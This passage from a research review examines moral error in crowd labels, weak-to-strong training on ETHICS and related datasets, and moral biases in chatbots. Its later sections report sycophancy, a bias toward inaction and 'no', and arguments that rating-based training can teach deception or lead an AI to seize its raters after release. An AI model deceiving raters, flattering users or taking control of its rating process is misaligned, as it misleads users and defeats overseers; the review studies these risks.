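Changing a question can also give people a legitimate reason to answer differently. Fleisig and colleagues describe a study in which annotators were less willing to say that an outfit broke a dress code than to say that it had the features the code prohibited. The annotators may have been thinking of the person who would face a penalty, which would explain the apparent inconsistency. Demaree-Cotton likewise thinks it may matter whether a dilemma is about "you" or about a stranger called Jim, because readers know more about their own motives and abilities.

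Finally, some questions may have no single right answer. Fleisig and colleagues argue that reasonable people who fully understand a labelling task can still have different values. Two people might agree on every fact about an assisted suicide and disagree about how much weight autonomy deserves. On an anti-realist view, each could be right by her own standard, so outvoting one of them would not correct an error. Even if one of them is wrong, she has not made a careless mistake.

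### How much moral error would cancel

Random slips make people give the wrong verdict on hard dilemmas roughly 8 to 14 per cent of the time, and pooling labels from different people removes nearly all of this error. If eleven people would agree on a case if nobody slipped, but each slips 8 per cent of the time, their majority verdict is wrong in fewer than one in 10,000 cases.

Order and wording cause further errors. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong kept the order the same in their first two rounds, so the reversals they found do not already include order effects. In Demaree-Cotton's review, verdicts differed between versions by an average of 20 percentage points. A person whose verdict depends on the version is wrong in one of the two, so at least 10 per cent of those verdicts were wrong because of the version. A majority vote does not reliably remove these errors. The majority changed sides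 between versions in 9 of the 30 cases, and in each of those cases it was wrong in one version. If everybody saw the same version, 15 per cent of the majority labels would therefore be wrong for this reason.

A developer can turn order effects into random errors by giving each labeller the stories in a different order. The learner cannot predict these errors, because a story's text doesn't show when the labeller read it. The text does show the wording, so the learner could still predict errors that wording causes. To reduce those, the developer would have to collect labels on several wordings of each story and combine them.

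These figures suggest that asking more people would cancel about half of the error revealed by inconsistent judgments on such dilemmas, 8 to 14 points out of 18 to 24. Most of the rest would cancel if the developer also varied the order and the wording. The estimate is rough because it combines different studies and includes only the statistically significant order and wording effects. Everyday verdicts probably contain less error of both kinds.

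No comparable figure exists for moral error as a whole, because nobody has measured the consistent part.

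## Experiments that train or elicit moral judgments

Four of the 22 language datasets that Burns and colleagues used in OpenAI's weak-to-strong experiments come from ETHICS, a large collection of moral questions for testing language models. The published figures do not show how well GPT-4 did on those four, because the researchers replaced the datasets' names with randomly ordered numbers for confidentiality.

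Other teams have since reported results on named moral datasets, and some have trained models on far larger sets of moral labels. Nearly all scored their models against ordinary people's judgments, so the results are limited evidence on whether a model can correct those judgments.

### What ETHICS asks and who decided the answers

Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*, introduced ETHICS, which has more than 130,000 examples in five parts.

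| Part | What the model has to decide | In OpenAI's experiments? |
|---|---|---|
| Justice | Whether a reason for treating someone differently, or a claim to deserve something, is reasonable | Yes |
| Deontology | Whether an excuse for refusing a request, or a duty attached to a role, is reasonable | Yes |
| Virtue | Whether a character trait fits a person's behaviour | Yes |
| Utilitarianism | Which of two situations is more pleasant | Yes |
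| Commonsense | Whether the narrator clearly should not have done something | No |

Only the commonsense part of ETHICS requires a direct judgment of whether somebody acted wrongly, and OpenAI left it out. One utilitarianism example compares eating a sour apple with eating a laundry detergent pod. A model can answer that without any view about what people ought to do. *Is ETHICS about ethics?* (2024) argues more broadly that the prompts do not measure adherence to the theories they are named after. For example, the deontology prompts test whether a model can follow certain rules, but following them is compatible with every theory in the collection.

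Paid online workers wrote most of the scenarios. Other workers relabelled them, and the researchers discarded scenarios with low agreement. They also avoided divisive topics such as mercy killing and capital punishment. They wanted clear-cut cases, so "I broke into a building" counts as wrong even though a firefighter might have a good reason to do it. The workers were English speakers from the United States, Canada and Great Britain.

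An agreement filter removes careless mistakes much better than it removes shared ones. In the earlier worked example, each labeller is right 70 per cent of the time on ordinary stories and 35 per cent of the time on the fifth of stories that most people misjudge. If a developer collects five labels per story and keeps only stories on which at least four agree, the share of wrong labels falls from 37 to 20 per cent. But the proportion of wrong labels that come from misjudged stories rises from 35 to 78 per cent. The filter is most likely to keep a moral error when almost everybody makes it. If the labellers were right only 5 per cent of the time on a misjudged story, it would pass the filter 98 per cent of the time, compared with 56 per cent for an ordinary story.

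A high PGR on ETHICS means that the student has recovered human judgments, as in OpenAI's reward-modelling task, so a student that corrected the consensus would lose points. Hendrycks and colleagues describe the task as predicting widespread moral judgments, and for the utilitarianism part they told workers to rank situations from the perspective of a typical person from the US.

Some parts of such a dataset may contain little consensus to recover. *JETHICS* (2025), a Japanese counterpart, reports agreement of 0.78 for duties attached to roles but only 0.18 for utilitarianism, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

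### Weak-to-strong training on moral datasets

EleutherAI repeated OpenAI's language tasks with open models and did name the datasets. On three of the ETHICS sets, the supervisor, the student and the ceiling all scored above 0.999 on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, so there was no gap to recover. Such high scores on moral questions are surprising for a supervisor with half a billion parameters, and something in the format may have revealed the answers. The remaining ETHICS set is presumably among the 21 datasets on which the team saw gains.

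The commonsense part produced a very different result. Guo and Yang (2024), in *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment*, used it with four pairs of open models:

| Supervisor → student | Supervisor | Student, ordinary training | Student, filtered labels | Strong ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B → Llama 2 13B | 79.0% | 67.2% | 81.3% | 84.2% |
| Llama 2 7B → Mistral 7B | 79.0% | 73.4% | 81.6% | 89.8% |
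| Llama 2 7B → Llama 3 8B | 79.0% | 60.5% | 80.4% | 86.5% |
| Mistral 7B → Llama 3 8B | 89.4% | 66.9% | 82.9% | 86.5% |

With ordinary training, every student did worse than its supervisor. The PGRs for the first three pairs were −2.25, −0.52 and −2.44, and the fourth pair had no meaningful PGR because its supervisor was more accurate than the ceiling. All four students beat their supervisors on a general-knowledge test in the same study.

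Copied moral errors cannot explain Llama 3's score of 60.5 per cent, although the result looks like strong evidence against correction in moral cases. A student that copied the Llama 2 supervisor exactly would have scored 79 per cent, so Llama 3 must have disagreed with its supervisor on at least 18.5 per cent of the questions, and mostly for the worse. Something went wrong in training that had little to do with the supervisor's moral views.

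For the filter in the table, Guo and Yang put each question to the supervisor several times with the answer choices in different orders, then kept the half of the questions on which its answers varied least. Two answer choices have only two possible orders, so the filter mainly drops questions on which the supervisor changed its verdict when the choices were swapped. With the filter, three of the four students did slightly better than their supervisors, which suggests that students trained on the unfiltered labels may have been learning to prefer one answer position.

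Guo and Yang suggest using their method on human annotators as well. A developer could ask each rater the same question in several forms and discard the questions she answers inconsistently. Like other checks for careless labels, this would miss a prejudice that a rater applies every time. A version of the method that weights labels by consistency would give the labels reflecting that prejudice the most influence.

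*A Pilot Study of Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Safety, Toxicity, and Legal Reasoning* (Ye, Xiao and Hui, 2024) tested judgments closer to those that chatbot developers need, though its models were small and already old in 2024. In the safety task, the smallest version of GPT-2 supervised the next size up in telling unsafe requests from safe ones. The supervisor scored 72.5 per cent, the student 75.0 and the ceiling 86.3, for a PGR of 18 per cent. Combining the votes of several supervisors raised the student's score to 75.4 per cent, but PGR fell to 17 per cent because the supervisors had improved too.

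In the toxicity task, models continued a piece of text and an automated service rated the toxicity of the continuation. The average rating was 0.259 for the supervisor, 0.222 for the student and 0.200 for the ceiling. The paper gives the PGR as 0.373, but that is the share of the gap that remained. By the paper's own formula, the student recovered (0.259 − 0.222)/(0.259 − 0.200), or about 63 per cent of the gap. The student also improved on its supervisor in the legal task, which was to decide whether an extract from a privacy policy was relevant to a question.

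These tasks have practical value, but they provide little evidence about moral correction. The toxicity result shows that the rating service scored the student's text better than the supervisor's, so any prejudice in that service would have counted as correct. In the safety task, ChatGPT wrote the safe requests and the unsafe ones came from other collections, so a student might have learned to recognize ChatGPT's style.

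### Delphi and the accuracy of averages

In *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) tried to teach a model moral judgment on a much larger scale. They assembled the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of 1.7 million crowd judgments on everyday situations, and trained an 11-billion-parameter language model, Delphi, on it. Delphi judged new examples from the collection correctly 92.8 per cent of the time, compared with 60.2 per cent for GPT-3, which they had not trained on the collection.

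Delphi could also adjust its judgments to context. It rated killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as fine, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong. Delphi outperformed GPT-3, which Jiang and colleagues took as a sign that developers need to teach models morality explicitly.

They also acknowledged that Delphi had pervasive biases and inconsistencies. To look for bias between social groups, they checked whether the model would affirm each of 38 rights, based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, for each of 213 identities, such as women, poor people and people from a given country (8,094 combinations in all). Training on the Norm Bank did not eliminate bias, even though the collection includes material meant to reduce it. A model can predict crowd verdicts very well overall and still treat some groups differently for no good reason.

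In the 92.8 per cent figure, "correct" means "in agreement with the crowd". *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2026) compares this with arithmetic. Many people believe that dividing a number always makes it smaller. Nobody would call a system good at arithmetic for perfectly predicting people's answers, because it would reproduce that mistake.

Jiang and colleagues would accept much of this, since they present Delphi as a description of what people think. They place it within the framework of the philosopher John Rawls, who proposed in 1951 to build an account of ethics from the considered judgments of many people. He later added that one must sometimes reject widely held beliefs because they conflict with principles of justice, and revise both judgments and principles until they fit together. Delphi collects people's judgments, but nothing in its training carries out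 this second part of Rawls's method, which is the part that could correct a shared error.

*Diagnosing Moral Reasoning Acquisition in Language Models* (2025) suggests that models trained on moral data generalize to a new situation only when it closely resembles the training cases in the model's internal representation. If so, there is reason to doubt that a model could correct some of its teachers' errors by extending good judgments about one kind of case to another. Sound labels on how people treat their neighbours, for example, would help with a story about a despised minority only if the model already represented the two kinds of story as alike.

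Kilov and colleagues tried to score moral thinking without counting agreement on verdicts. They asked six language models from 2024 and early 2025 which features of a case mattered, how much and why, and what else one would need to know. They gave the same questions to members of the public, and 590 other people compared pairs of answers without an answer key. On cases from published collections, four of the models did significantly better than the public at identifying the relevant features, and none did significantly worse. On new cases that buried the relevant features among irrelevant details, several models did significantly worse than people.

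The judges in this study were also ordinary people, so their prejudices could have influenced the scores. But a person can recognize a good reason she had not thought of herself, so a model could do somewhat better than its judges, which would be impossible on a test that counted agreement with their verdicts.

### Eliciting moral verdicts without human labels

If moral labels contain shared errors, one response is to stop using them. Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, presented in 2026, had pretrained models label moral cases with no human verdicts to learn from. They used Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), a method that another team had published the year before. It searches for the set of labels that hangs together best in the model's own estimation:

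1. Give random labels to a few cases.
2. Pick a case, new or already labelled, and propose a label for it.
3. Repair any contradictions, such as "A is better than B" alongside "B is better than A".
4. Score the whole set. For each case, take the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to its label after reading all the other cases and their labels. Add these up, and subtract a penalty for contradictions.
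5. Keep the change if the score rises. Occasionally keep it even if the score falls, so that the search does not get stuck.
6. Repeat, and if desired fine-tune the model on the finished labels.

Alizadeh and colleagues applied ICM to four open models with between 7 and 70 billion parameters. For every model, ICM's labels agreed with the crowd's on at least 81 per cent of 2,024 cases from the Norm Bank. Simply asking the pretrained models gave much worse results, barely above chance for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. For three of the four models, fine-tuning on ICM's labels gave slightly higher accuracy than fine-tuning on human labels.

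The gains on ETHICS varied between parts of the benchmark. Accuracy on commonsense cases rose from 67 to 96 per cent for Mistral and from 65 to 86 per cent for the smaller Llama. Accuracy on utilitarian comparisons rose less, from 49 to 60 per cent for Mistral and from 52 to 60 per cent for Llama. Models fine-tuned on human labels still did better than ICM's raw labels, but fine-tuning on ICM's labels closed the gap on most parts.

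These results weaken the case for moral textbooks, a case Jiang and colleagues based on GPT-3. Models seem to learn much of what crowds think about everyday morality during pretraining, and a developer can elicit it without giving them any answers. But some of this apparent knowledge may be memorized, because ETHICS has been public since 2020 and the models may have read parts of it. Kilov and colleagues raise the same worry about published moral cases in general. The Norm Bank includes the commonsense part of ETHICS, so the two tests overlap.

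Both kinds of fine-tuned model were tested against the crowd's answers, so the comparison with human labels does not show that ICM surpassed human judgment. The model trained on ICM's labels predicted the crowd slightly better, perhaps because its labels contained fewer random slips. The margin may also be chance, since a score of 85 per cent on 2,024 cases has a standard error of about 0.8 points. The two models also had different starting points. By the paper's description, the one trained on human labels began as a finished chatbot and the other as a pretrained model.

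The high agreement with the crowd is rather discouraging for the question of correction. If a model can reconstruct the crowd's verdicts on everyday cases without seeing any labels, then it can already represent those verdicts easily, including the mistaken ones, and so can easily copy them.

### The human-rights test

Alizadeh and colleagues also ran ICM on the human-rights statements from the Delphi project, where the expected answers come from the Universal Declaration rather than the crowd. Pretrained models failed to affirm a right in 11.97 per cent of cases and chatbots in 9.85 per cent, compared with 4.1 per cent for ICM's labels. Of the results described so far, this comes closest to showing that a model can do better than the prejudices in its training text, but there are several reasons to be careful with it.

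One problem with the test is its wording. It has a "current-world" version, such as "poor people have the right to own property", and an "ideal-world" version that replaces "have" with "should have". A model could reasonably treat the current-world version as a claim about the law. Nearly a third of the statements concern people from particular countries, and some governments do deny their citizens the rights in question. If a model answered "false" for that reason, the test would count an accurate report of injustice as prejudice. All the models failed less often with the ideal-world wording. Alizadeh and colleagues suggest that models have learned the human aspiration to be free of bias, but treating the current-world statements as claims about the law would produce the same pattern.

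Every statement also affirms a right, so a model that always answered "true" would get a perfect score. ICM favours labels that the model can predict from one another, and identical labels are very easy to predict. Part of the improvement may therefore come from ICM giving every statement the same label. Adding false statements, such as "rich people have the right to enslave others", would show how much of the improvement comes from this.

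Failures fell by more than 60 per cent for categories such as race, physical appearance and socioeconomic status, and fell least for religion, sexual orientation and gender identity. People still disagree a good deal in print about the last three, so a search for coherent labels may help mainly where the pretraining text is already mostly consistent. The law on these subjects also varies between countries, so the factual reading could explain this pattern too.

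More fundamentally, a prejudice can be coherent. Suppose ICM labels 20 stories about starving men who steal bread, ten with familiar names and ten with foreign ones. One set of labels excuses all 20 men, and another excuses only those with familiar names. Both sets follow a simple rule, so the model can predict each label from the others. If it gives every label a probability of 0.95 under the fair rule, the score is 20 × ln 0.95, or −1.03. If the pretraining text has made the prejudiced rule slightly more familiar to the model, the probabilities might be 0.96 and the score −0.82. ICM would then select the prejudiced labels because their score is higher.

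The penalty for contradictions would not prevent this, because the stories are about different men. A developer could add a rule that names must not affect the verdict, but the correction would then come from her, as it would with any list of irrelevant features. Alizadeh and colleagues cite earlier work in which methods based purely on consistency relied on irrelevant features. They add that ICM seems to work only when the concept a developer wants is already prominent in the model. In a society with a shared moral error, the mistaken concept would probably be more prominent.

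### How to test for correction of a shared error

To test whether a model can correct its teachers, researchers need cases where the majority label is wrong and a reason to trust another verdict. They can get these in at least three ways.

Researchers could plant a known prejudice in a student's training labels. They would start with moral stories on which a careful panel agrees, choose a feature such as a foreign-sounding name, and reverse the labels on stories that have it. They would train one student on these labels and another on labels with the same number of random reversals, then compare both students' judgments with the panel's. Burns and colleagues did much the same with non-moral questions, using a rule to choose which labels to flip.

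The most informative version would vary the share of reversed labels. A student that only follows the majority will switch to the prejudiced verdict when about half the labels on such stories are wrong. If a student keeps giving the fair verdict until 80 per cent are wrong, it must be drawing on something besides those labels, such as pretraining or similar stories about other people. Repeating the test with larger students would help settle whether more capable students copy their teachers' errors more or less, a point on which Yudkowsky and the weak-to-strong results seem to disagree.

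The choice of prejudice also matters. Modern text contains so much condemnation of ethnic prejudice that a student might reject it just by following the majority view in what it has read. A prejudice with hardly any arguments against it in that text would be a harder test, and would more closely resemble an error that our own society has not noticed.

**Training on texts from before a moral change.** A team could pretrain a model only on writing from before 1750, fine-tune it on verdicts typical of the time, and ask it whether buying a household slave is acceptable. Both the labels and most of the text would favour the wrong answer, and few people now doubt what the right one is. The team would need to remove later editors' introductions and notes, which could reveal the right answer. A more serious obstacle is that far less text survives from that period than large models need.

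Such a test also needs to control for contrariness. A model that tended to side with dissenters would condemn slavery, but it would also endorse minority opinions of the time that nearly everyone still rejects. Only a model that condemned slavery and rejected those other opinions would show moral discernment.

**Scoring on paired framings.** Researchers could collect human labels for each case in two equivalent wordings and look for cases where the majority verdict changes. Kilov and colleagues report that other researchers have run a related test on models that had scored above people on ethics datasets. Rewording a case without changing its moral content could reverse the models' verdicts. So a high score for matching the consensus does not guarantee even that a model's judgments are consistent.

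A student that gives the same verdict on both wordings of a story has not necessarily corrected an error. If the human majority changed its verdict between the wordings, it was right on exactly one of them, while a consistent student is right on both or neither. A student that answered "not wrong" to every story would be perfectly consistent, so the test set should also include pairs whose verdicts ought to differ. ETHICS contains many scenarios that differ by only a few words but have opposite labels. Researchers would still need a trusted verdict from elsewhere for the pairs on which the majority changed sides, but they would know which cases to send to a panel.

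## Moral biases observed in models trained on human text and ratings

Chatbots learn from human writing, example answers and human ratings. If this training corrected people's moral errors, chatbots should show fewer of the biases that psychologists find in people. Researchers have looked for these biases mostly by asking a model the same question in two equivalent forms.

### Inaction and the word "no"

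Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, gave 22 dilemmas to several language models and to a representative sample of 285 Americans. Nine of the dilemmas set self-interest against the common good, such as whether to save water in a drought. The other 13 mostly set the better outcome against a moral rule. The models were more altruistic than people in the self-interest dilemmas. In the other 13, they usually recommended doing nothing, and they favored inaction more strongly than people did. Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*, adds that the models favored inaction whether or not acting broke a rule. People also judge harmful acts more harshly than harmful omissions, so the models exaggerated a human tendency.

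Some of the models' altruism depended on the same tendency. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives the example of someone who hates a job that helps many people. People chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether it meant acting or carrying on as before. The four models (GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1) also chose it about half the time when it meant acting, but 99.25 per cent of the time when it meant carrying on. A researcher who tested only the second case would have concluded that the models were almost always altruistic.

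A second study, with 474 people, found that most of the models also leaned towards answering "no", so rewording a question could reverse their advice. A third, with 491 people, found the same with everyday conflicts from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?", where users ask strangers whether they have behaved badly. According to 404 Media, the wording of these questions moved people's answers by 4.6 percentage points on average and the models' by 9.8 to 33.7 points.

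Cheung and colleagues then compared three versions of Llama 3.1. The chatbot version had strong biases towards inaction and "no". The pretrained version, which had learned only from text, did not, and neither did Centaur, a version fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments. This suggests that chatbots don't simply copy these biases from human text, and that something in chatbot training introduced them.

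Such training could exaggerate a human leaning even if the raters made no unusual mistakes. Suppose raters comparing two pieces of advice prefer the one that recommends inaction 60 per cent of the time. A model that reproduced their choices would do the same, but a model tuned to give whichever answer scores higher would recommend inaction every time. Nobody has shown that this happened to Llama. Chatbot training also includes example answers and training to refuse dangerous requests, and either could have taught the model that "no" is the safe reply.

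### Newer models

The models in that study are now old, but Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, tested 13 models, some of them newer, on 218 pairs of questions. In one pair, a driver has hit a deer and a friend can end its suffering by killing it. In the first question, the friend is waiting for instructions, and the model is asked whether the driver will tell him to go ahead. In the second, the friend is about to kill the deer, and the model is asked whether the driver will stop him. Answering "no" to both means letting the deer suffer in the first case and die in the second, so the two answers have only inaction in common. Answering "yes" to both is inconsistent in the opposite way, because the answers have only action in common.

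| Model | "No" to both | "Yes" to both | Same outcome both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 55.0% | 0.9% | 44.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 29.8% | 4.6% | 65.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.1% | 5.0% | 45.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11.0% | 4.6% | 84.4% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 27.4% | 8.4% | 64.2% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 16.5% | 1.4% | 82.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.9% | 0.5% | 81.7% |
| Grok 4.3 | 11.9% | 14.7% | 73.4% |
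| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6.3% | 22.7% | 71.0% |
| GPT-4o | 6.0% | 8.7% | 85.3% |

A model that answered at random would say "no" to both questions a quarter of the time and "yes" to both a quarter of the time, so the difference between the first two columns is better evidence of a leaning than the first column alone. By that measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5 leans clearly towards inaction, while Grok, Gemini and GPT-4o lean the other way, some slightly and some strongly. GPT-4o was among the models that favoured inaction in the earlier study, so the result evidently depends on the scenarios and the prompt.

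In all three model families tested at two sizes, the larger model was more consistent. This is encouraging, but Lee and colleagues warn against generalizing from it, because the two sizes may also have been trained differently. They did not test people on the same pairs, so we cannot tell from their figures whether any model is less biased than a human. They also chose scenarios likely to bring out the bias, keeping those on which a language model reached opposite verdicts when told to reason from different moral theories. The eight models in their main test answered "no" to both questions in a pair an average of 30 per cent of the time on the chosen scenarios and about 17 per cent on a random sample of the full set.

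Asking those eight models to reason step by step cut the average share of "no" to both from 30 to 14 per cent. But the share of "yes" to both rose from 6 to 14 per cent, so about half of the improvement came from replacing one inconsistency with the other. Asking a model to give a tentative answer first and then argue against it raised the share of "no" to both to 40 per cent.

Another weakness of the test is that inaction and the word "no" go together in every pair, so a model that merely favours the word would appear to favour inaction.

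*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) separated some of these influences in ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families, using 20 dilemmas and 1.35 million trials. Huang asked each model whether it approved of an action and whether it opposed it, listing the options as "yes or no" in some trials and "no or yes" in others. For each order, Huang took the model's rate of supporting the action when support meant saying "yes" and subtracted its rate when support meant saying "no". The difference ranges from −1 to 1 and is zero for a model whose two answers agree.

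If the difference is −0.6 when "yes" comes first and −0.2 when "no" comes first, the average, −0.4, is a bias towards the word "no", because it remains when the order changes. The first value differs from that average by −0.2, which is a bias towards whichever word comes last. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning, the total was −0.91, with −0.70 from the word and −0.21 from the position. So at least some of that model's apparent moral caution is probably a bias towards the word "no".

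Huang also replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B. With its reasoning switched off, GPT-5.6-Luna had seemed almost unbiased in the yes/no test, at −0.08, but with neutral labels it showed a bias of 0.42 towards the option that affirmed what the question proposed. A developer using only the yes/no test would have ranked it among the best models. All 23 combinations of model and reasoning setting showed at least one bias of this sort, though all of these biases were small in Claude Opus 5 at maximum reasoning.

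These are errors, since one of two contradictory answers must be wrong, but they are poor examples of a student inheriting its teacher's moral mistakes. When Huang let the models state their decisions in free text, they agreed well with the models' numerical ratings of the same actions (median correlation 0.87). The models apparently had fairly stable verdicts that the yes/no format distorted.

### Order and social groups

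The order of the options can also affect models where it does not affect people. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) repeated an experiment in which a man and a woman appear in either order. After accounting for the other factors, order explained about 0.2 per cent of the remaining variation in people's answers, compared with 12 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 27 per cent for GPT-4o. These percentages exaggerate the difference if repeated runs of one model vary less than answers from different people, because a shift of the same size then explains more of the variation. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) treats it as unsettled whether order and wording affect models more than they affect people.

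Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that changing the option labels from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could alter models' moral choices. They concluded that earlier findings about those choices do not hold up, because the earlier studies had not separated a preference for an outcome from a preference for how it was presented.

With that caution, there is evidence that models treat social groups differently. In *Bias in Decision-Making for AI's Ethical Dilemmas*, Xu, Zhu and Yan tested nine models on four dilemmas in 50,400 trials, varying legally protected characteristics, and report significant biases. In *Road Rage Against the Machine*, Chu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that people and models share a bias toward assigning more blame to driverless cars.

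*Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* compared how people and 52 models choose whom a driverless car should spare in an unavoidable crash. Commercial models, and open models with more than 10 billion parameters, came relatively close to human preferences. The comparison covers how many people are saved, whether they are fit or obese, and whether their social status is high or low. As on ETHICS, a model that corrected a preference people share, such as favoring the fit over the obese, would score worse.

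Models have sometimes done better than people on tests with a known answer. In *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models*, ChatGPT models avoided reasoning traps far more often than people did, although their immediate predecessors had fallen for them more often than people did. Anyone can check the solutions to those puzzles, so developers can train on correct answers even if most people get the puzzles wrong. Few moral questions have answers that can be checked this way. Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026), in *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*, also caution, as their title indicates, against treating a lack of bias as good judgment.

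### Selecting for high ratings

A chatbot tuned on ratings of its own answers can find the cases that people misjudge, as the simulated robot hand did. A small error rate in those ratings can therefore do more harm than the same error rate in a fixed set of labels.

Choosing the highest-rated answer can make a rare rating error common, even when the raters are no less accurate than before. Suppose that 1 per cent of a model's possible answers are bad advice that raters mistakenly score above everything else. In a fixed set of labels, this is one mistake in a hundred. But if the model writes ten answers and keeps the one with the highest score, the chance that it keeps a bad one is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10 per cent. The chance rises to 63 per cent with 100 answers and nearly 100 per cent with 1,000.

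In *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, an exchange with the more pessimistic John Wentworth, Eli Tyre pointed out that when raters score a model's own outputs, they penalize the misrepresentations they catch and reward the ones they miss, so training may turn an accidental misrepresentation into a skilful deception. He first thought that developers could avoid this by having people rate a fixed set of outcomes and training a reward model on those ratings, but then realized that the AI would learn to exploit the reward model instead.

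At 20, Tyre decided to maximize the number of pages he read each day, and he drifted towards lighter books. Page counts might be a tolerable measure of how much someone has read until she uses them to choose books, because she then looks for books in which a page is worth little.

Wentworth agreed that feedback on a model's outputs creates a lethal problem, but he thought it was distinct from the one in Yudkowsky's item 20. He worried that the AI would come to aim at the rating process itself. Tyre objected that training would penalize any attempt to seize the raters and force them to press the approval button. Wentworth answered that an AI that understood its training would avoid this in a simulation, because the real raters would mark it down, but might do it after release, when it could reach the real raters. His argument assumes a far more capable system than the chatbots in these studies,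 but the selection effect in the 1 per cent example doesn't require the model to understand its training.

### How far training moves the model

Zack Davis replied to this kind of argument in the discussion below his dialogue, again in the voice of Simplicia. Developers usually penalize a chatbot for moving too far from the pretrained model. They measure the distance by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of ln(new probability/old probability) over the new model's answers. Davis argued that literally threatening or bribing a rater would be a large departure from what a pretrained model does, so the penalty should discourage it. He expected some flattery, which is a much smaller departure.

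Davis's evidence was an experiment by Stiennon and colleagues (2020), who tuned a model to write summaries and varied the strength of this penalty. As they relaxed it, the reward model's scores kept rising, but human raters liked the summaries more at first and then less. The reward model had learned to give high scores to triple question marks and the phrase "pls halp". Davis also cited Gao and colleagues (2022), who found that the size of the tuned model made little difference to this kind of failure. Both findings concern the reward model's errors in predicting what raters like, not the raters' own mistakes.

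Writing as Doomimir, Wentworth objected that nobody had shown mathematically how a small divergence protects anything people care about. He added that pretraining on the internet makes it easier for a model to exploit people's simple, predictable mistakes.

A short calculation shows where each of them has a point. To raise the share of some kind of answer from p to q, training must move the model by at least

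q ln(q/p) + (1−q) ln((1−q)/(1−p))

Raising an answer's frequency from 1 per cent in the pretrained model to 90 per cent requires a divergence of at least 3.8 from that model. If the answer starts at 40 per cent, the minimum is 0.55, about a seventh as much. A penalty on divergence can therefore block unusual exploits while still letting a common prejudice become nearly universal. Pretraining text contains very little bribery of raters but a great deal of ordinary moral prejudice, so the penalty protects least against the errors that matter most to whether a learner can correct its teachers.

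### Flattery

Flattery, or sycophancy, is a model's tendency to agree with what the user believes. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* found warnings about it in nine articles, and attributed it to models that favor users' satisfaction over their safety or the accuracy of an answer. The review is concerned with chatbots that confirm users' delusions or prejudices. According to Davis, if developers adjust a model's outputs towards what raters want to hear, the model becomes more likely to say it.

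Raters who reward agreement make unusual errors, which depend on who is asking as well as on the case. Suppose that 70 of 100 people judge an act correctly and 30 do not. If they label the act, a learner that follows the majority label gets it right. Now suppose that each person instead tells a chatbot their opinion, asks for a verdict, and approves of any answer that agrees. A model that always gives the correct verdict earns 70 approvals, while one that echoes the user earns 100 and is wrong 30 times. A majority vote would have removed those 30 errors, but the echoing model repeats them because each user's opinion is in the conversation.

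The Reddit questions show that flattery is hard to recognize from answers alone. 404 Media describes pairs that ask, in effect, "Am I in the wrong for doing this?" and "Am I in the wrong if I don't?" A model that answers "no" to both reassures the user whatever she decides. It could be flattering her, or it could simply be biased towards the word "no". In the other dilemmas, where the questions ask for a decision or for approval, a "no" flatters nobody, so flattery cannot explain all of the yes–no bias. Flattery may add to the bias in personal disputes, where people are also most likely to ask a chatbot for moral support.

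### When people prefer the model's advice

Maximilian Maier, a researcher on the study of inaction, told Dolan that in another experiment people had rated language models' advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than an expert ethicist's. Maier concluded that advice can look compelling without being sound, rather than that the student had surpassed its teachers.

If 80 of 100 judges get a case wrong, an adviser who gives the correct verdict with a good argument might persuade 20 of them. With the 20 judges who already agreed, that adviser gets 40 votes and loses to one who repeated the majority's mistake in graceful prose and changed nobody's mind. On cases that the judges get right, both advisers might give the same verdict, and the votes would go to the better writer. An adviser can therefore win high approval while sharing any number of the judges' errors. Developers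 also trained the chatbot to obtain ratings much like these, so a good score partly confirms that the training worked.

Approval also depends on things unrelated to the quality of the advice. In *A moral Turing test*, 153 people read answers to moral dilemmas from other people and from two GPT-3.5 models, and agreed more with an answer when they believed a human had written it.

### Several causes for the same bias

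A finished model's behavior usually doesn't show where a bias came from. A chatbot that blames driverless cars too readily might have learned this from news stories, from example answers written by the developer's staff, or from raters who share the bias. Developers disclose little about these sources. Comparing a pretrained model with its chatbot version narrows the possibilities, but outsiders can do this only when the developer releases both, and fine-tuning combines several kinds of training. The result for Llama also may not hold for other biases. *Relative Value Encoding in Large Language Models* reports preliminary evidence that models with no fine-tuning or human feedback have a different bias, an excessive preference for options that did well relative to their alternatives.

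The absence of a bias is just as ambiguous. If a chatbot judges a man with a foreign-sounding name by the same standard as everyone else, it may have generalized from its teachers' better judgments, or its developer may have corrected the bias by training it to follow a rule against ethnic prejudice.
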